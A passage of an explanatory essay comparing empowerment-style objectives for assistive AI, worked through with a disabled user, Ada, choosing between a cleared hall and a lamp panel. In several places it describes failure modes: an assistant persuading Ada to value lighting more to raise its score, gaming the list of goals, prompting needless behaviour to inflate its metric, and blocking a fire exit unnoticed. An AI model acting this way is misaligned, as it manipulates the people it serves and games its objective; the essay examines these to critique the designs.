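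However, the answers can't be used to determine how many outcomes an assistant should count. Suppose Ada always says that two situations in the same room are more alike than two in different rooms. Two embeddings fit her answers. Both put rooms a distance of 1 apart, but the first puts lamp patterns 0.5 apart and the second puts them 0.01 apart. If the assistant counts situations more than 0.1 apart as different outcomes, it will hand over the lamp panel under the first embedding and clear the hall under the second. Ada's answers are consistent with both because she only compares distances and never says how large a distance has to be before it counts.

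The designer could let Ada answer "these two are the same for my purposes" and merge the situations she identifies. That would give the assistant a usable partition, but Ada would then be judging what matters to her, not just what looks alike. These judgments can differ because, going by looks, she may well pair nearly identical pictures of her front door bolted and unbolted rather than match either with a picture taken in the dark, although only the bolt determines whether she can leave.

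The choice of questions matters too. Questions about randomly chosen recordings will seldom include Ada's rare calls for help, just as random training batches seldom did. The designer can add such calls on purpose, but only after recognizing that they might matter. The answers also depend on whom the designer asks, since people who can walk may see little difference between a hall with a step and one without.

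*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) points out that earlier methods for learning from people, including similarity questions, relied on hand-defined features or simple descriptions such as positions. If those features omit Ada's bedroom door, her answers can't add it. The paper's own method uses people's preferences to shape a representation of camera images, which directly brings in information about their goals.

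These researchers use the representation to learn a reward function. Unlike an empowerment calculation, a reward function can still give little weight to a difference that people notice but don't care about.

### Weighing the goals people might have

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment*, the hackathon submission with the desert sand and the Sokoban helper, replaces the count of outcomes with a probability distribution $p$ over *utility functions*. A utility function $U$ gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. The assistant scores a situation by

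$$\sum_U p(U) \; \mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{people aim for } U \text{ from here}\,]$$

For each utility function, the assistant estimates how well people would do by that function if they tried to maximize it, and then averages the estimates. Kreps's formula for people whose tastes may change has the same structure. Sand patterns add almost nothing to the average because hardly any plausible utility function depends on them. A Rubik's cube adds little for a beginner, who can't reach a pattern on purpose. A result nearly as good as the target gets nearly full credit.

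Suppose there is a probability $w$ that Ada wants some lamp pattern other than the present one. Otherwise she wants to be in one of the four rooms, each with the same probability. Attaining her goal is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. Clearing the hall lets her attain every room goal but no lamp goal. The panel lets her attain every lamp goal, and also the room goal that she has already attained by being where she is. The scores are

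$$\text{hall} = 1 - w, \qquad \text{panel} = \frac{1 - w}{4} + w$$

The two options have equal value when $w$, the probability of lamp goals, is 3/7, or about 43%. The assistant clears the hall below that threshold and hands over the panel above it. The number of lamps doesn't affect the threshold, so it would stay at 3/7 even with twelve lamps, which allow 4,096 patterns instead of 64.

Somebody still has to choose $w$. For now, the author recommends a very diverse set of utility functions with probabilities close to uniform. But with a uniform distribution, the result depends on how finely the designer divides the goals, as it did for the garden gnome. If the four rooms and the 63 other lamp patterns all get the same probability, $w$ is 63/67, or 94%, and the assistant hands over the panel. If the designer lists only one alternative to the present lighting, such as "dark", $w$ is 1/5, or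 20%, and the assistant clears the hall.

Under this approach, as in Kreps's model, the assistant has a reason to keep options open, because people will later know more about what they want. An assistant that pursued an average of everyone's goals could instead settle today on whatever looks best on average.

One experiment tested part of this idea by training a small agent on a version of Sokoban in which each box had to go on a target of its own colour. The colour of a "mystery box" became visible only after two steps. The agent waited to see the colour before pushing the box anywhere it couldn't retrieve it from. But the agent was pursuing its own goal, and there wasn't time to add a second player for it to assist.

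For a real system, the author imagines that any willing person or group could submit a utility function. Each function would be a computer program that reads a fixed list of public data sources, perhaps run by bodies such as the World Health Organization, and returns a number for how good the world currently is. People might misstate what they want in order to gain influence, and the author hopes to put liars at a disadvantage. People could also change their minds later. The author leaves open who would choose the final utility function and how.

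The list of data sources would itself be a representation. If none of them records whether people can shut their bedroom doors, no submitted program can give that ability any value.

The author worries most that an AI could influence the distribution. Suppose Ada's assistant has already installed the lamp panel and can't clear the hall. Its score is $(1-w)/4 + w$, which is 0.475 when $w$ is 0.3. If it persuaded her to care more about lighting, raising $w$ to 0.9, its score would increase to 0.925 without any change to what she can do. The author considers using the goals people would have in a world without the AI, but sees no feasible way to identify them.

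Another suggestion in the submission is to limit how fast the distribution can change, for example to some number of bits per year. This would slow manipulation, but also the assistant's response to genuine changes, such as a sudden loss of eyesight that made lighting far more important to Ada.

A high score doesn't show that the person was in charge, either. Ada's goal of being in the kitchen scores the same whether she gets there herself or the assistant carries her. The author suggests that utility functions could give extra value to outcomes that people bring about directly.

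### Counting the goals a person can attain

An assistant could also count how many goals a person can attain, without asking which of them the person has. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed such a measure, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derived a version of it from axioms.

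They define a goal $g$ as the set of states in which the person would consider it attained. "Be in the kitchen" covers all 64 lamp patterns that the flat can have while Ada is there. The person's *capability* for that goal in state $s$ is 1 if $s$ already belongs to $g$. Otherwise, as long as the episode continues, it is

$$C_g(s) = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[\,C_g(s')\,]$$

where $s'$ is the next state if the person pursues $g$. The factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that delays count against a goal. Capability is therefore the probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried, reduced for the time it would take. To calculate it, the assistant needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal, including the mistakes they would make.

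The measure of individual power adds up capabilities over all possible goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliable control. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain results is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, is worth 0 bits, because each result has a capability of one half, the four squared capabilities add up to 1, and the base-2 logarithm of 1 is 0.

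This measure deals better than empowerment with results that people can produce but can't aim at. A beginner who twists a Rubik's cube at random has so little capability for each new pattern that all the patterns together add almost nothing to the sum.

The measure can also detect controls that do the wrong thing. Suppose someone swaps the wiring of Ada's two light buttons, and she keeps pressing them as before. Her presses still determine which light comes on, so they carry 1 bit of information, but each press now lights the wrong room. Her capability for either light on a single press falls from 1 to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a measure can't guarantee that people attain anything if it stays the same when goals and results are mismatched in this way.

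Empowerment and attainable goals can rank situations differently even when every outcome is a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments of this kind, each with 50 situations. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Why dividing goals still changes the answer

Two of Heitzig and Potham's axioms concern which goals count. *Coverage* requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. *Neutrality* requires a person's power to depend only on how many goals they can attain to each degree, so no goal counts for more because of its content.

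Neither axiom determines how finely to divide the goals. In the next table, Ada makes no mistakes and the reduction for delay is small enough to ignore. The counts include goals she has already achieved, such as being in her current room.

| Possible goals | Clear the hall | Hand over the panel | Assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 4 goals, 2 bits | 1 goal, 0 bits | Hall |
| Four rooms and 64 lamp patterns | 5 goals, 2.3 bits | 65 goals, 6.0 bits | Panel |
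| Four rooms, "all off" and "at least one on" | 5 goals, 2.3 bits | 3 goals, 1.6 bits | Hall |

All three lists satisfy coverage, because Ada is always in one of the rooms. Under neutrality, the designer can't correct the second list by giving each lamp pattern a smaller weight.

Heitzig and Potham do place a limit on the number of options. They model a person who chooses among $k$ actions, each of which attains a different goal, and who picks the intended action $e^{\beta}$ times as often as any particular other one. A longer menu contains more goals but makes mistakes more likely, and the person's power is highest at about

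$$k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this gives about 19 options, whereas a robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many as possible.

The formula limits how many options the assistant offers, but not which ones. Nineteen lamp patterns are worth about 2.4 bits to such a person, and four rooms about 1.6. Even the overlong menu of 64 patterns is worth more than the rooms, at 1.9 bits. With the recommended menu of 19 options, a person would get the one they want only about 53% of the time. Setting $\zeta$ to 4 would shorten the menu to about six options and raise that figure to 80%.

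The division of goals also affects how the assistant shares its help. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people in a way that favours those who have least:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Here $h$ runs over the people, and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. This protection is meant to stop a robot from making one person powerful at another's expense. But suppose Ada and a flatmate can each reach four rooms, and the designer splits each of Ada's room goals into 16 versions, one for each lighting pattern she can set. Ada then has 6 bits of power and the flatmate has 2. With $\xi = 1$, opening a fifth room to the flatmate raises the combined score by about 0.3 bits, but opening one to Ada raises it by less than 0.02. The robot therefore has less reason to help Ada, because the more detailed list of her goals makes her look more powerful.

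### What Heitzig and Potham suggest

Heitzig and Potham are aware of part of this problem. In their 2026 paper, they warn that decisions about the world model's level of detail and about the possible goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so "wishful thinking". In an appendix, they add that a list of goals may contain many more variations of some goals than of others, or goals of very different breadth, which leaves room for manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, likewise say that a robot maximizing capability could game the choice of goals.

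They hope to obtain the goals from large language models, which contain statistical information about what people in general want. The assistant would then need no data about Ada's own goals. But people write about some goals in more detail than others, so a list drawn from their texts could contain dozens of ways to decorate a room and only one way for a wheelchair user to leave it.

The appendix suggests doing without a separate list by making every state a goal. If no two paths lead to the same state, power then follows the rule

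$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \text{aiming for } s')^{\zeta} \, 2^{I(s')}$$

The 1 stands for the present state, and the sum adds the states the person can go on to reach. No one has to choose goals, because the description of states determines them. If the description includes rooms and lamp patterns, clearing the hall is worth 2.3 bits and the panel 6.0. If it includes only rooms, clearing the hall is still worth 2.3 bits, but the panel is worth 1 bit. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had themselves considered using single states as goals and found this too specific, because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements".

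Another suggestion is to replace the plain sum with an average weighted by a prior over goals, which the assistant updates as it learns about the person. By choosing how quickly it learns, a designer could get anything from a purely empowering agent to an ordinary assistant that infers goals. In Ada's case, if the prior gives lamp goals a total probability of $w$, the threshold is still 3/7. But the assistant is no longer neutral and now has beliefs about what Ada wants.

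Experimental evidence is limited. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a gridworld where a locked door kept a simulated person from the goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The robot didn't know the goal, but the list of possible goals consisted of every open square, including the true goal. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when the list leaves something out.

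Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power, so they make the robot favour actions that score better on it without always choosing the best-scoring one. This may reduce the harm from omitting an option, but the robot still has no incentive to protect that option.

### Counting only what people already do

Effective empowerment depends on how a person actually behaves, so its information about values comes from that person's habits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents this as an advantage, because the assistant helps people reach the states they want instead of every possible state. People don't have to fill in a questionnaire or list their goals. A disconnected dial that Ada never touches adds nothing to her effective empowerment.

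In the toggle example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an assistant that counted present behaviour would reverse the robot's choice and open the routes. A person who acts only to reach one of the four goals has no reason to flip a toggle, so the toggles provide 0 bits of effective empowerment. The open routes provide 2 bits if the four goals are equally likely.

This works because the person in the example always acts the same way for a given goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that all of such a person's influence is information about the goal. Real people also fidget, and idly moving a hand through a tray of sand still adds to the score. The assistant could even raise the score by getting Ada to vary her behaviour for no reason, for example by suggesting a different lamp pattern every evening.

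The fire exit is the more serious problem. Suppose Ada has always left the building by the front door. If her assistant blocks the fire exit with a cupboard, she moves around as before, so her effective empowerment doesn't fall. Her ordinary empowerment would fall, provided the description records which exit she uses. An occasional fire drill would hardly help, because a rarely used option adds almost nothing to effective empowerment, as with Ada's calls for help.

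To protect the exit, the assistant would have to consider what Ada would do in a fire, which her recorded behaviour doesn't show. The measure proposed by Heitzig and Potham can do this if the list of goals includes "leave by the fire exit", because that goal then counts as much as any other. If the list includes only "leave the building", the exit matters only to the extent that the assistant's model predicts that something will block the front door.

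Habits also reflect the limits people have lived with. After months with boxes blocking her hall, Ada may have stopped trying to leave her room. If the assistant clears the hall and she still stays in her room for the first few weeks, the assistant gets no credit for clearing it. Nussbaum's objection to relying on the wishes of people who have adapted to deprivation applies even more strongly to their routines.

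### How goal-agnostic the assistant remains

Empowerment was appealing because it was supposed to let an assistant help a person without forming beliefs about what they want, and without anyone having to list their possible goals in advance.

Similarity questions are consistent with both promises as long as people judge only likeness. But those judgments don't determine a partition, and the obvious way to complete one is to ask people which differences matter. Counting present behaviour is also consistent with both promises, at least formally. However, Myers and colleagues wanted to avoid inferring goals partly because people change their minds and act against their own aims. An assistant that protects only what people do now is poorly prepared for either.

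An assistant that uses a distribution over utilities needs both a list of possible goals and beliefs about which of them a person has, although it can still help before it knows which goal is the right one. Heitzig and Potham's main proposal also needs a list, but its assistant holds no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. This difference is smaller than it seems, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that individual power equals a constant plus the logarithm of the average of $C_g^{\zeta}$ over the list, with every goal treated as equally likely. An assistant that claims no knowledge of Ada's goals therefore ranks situations exactly as it would if it believed that she was as likely to want any one of the 64 lamp patterns as to want the kitchen. If the distribution were explicit, she could at least read that belief and object to it.
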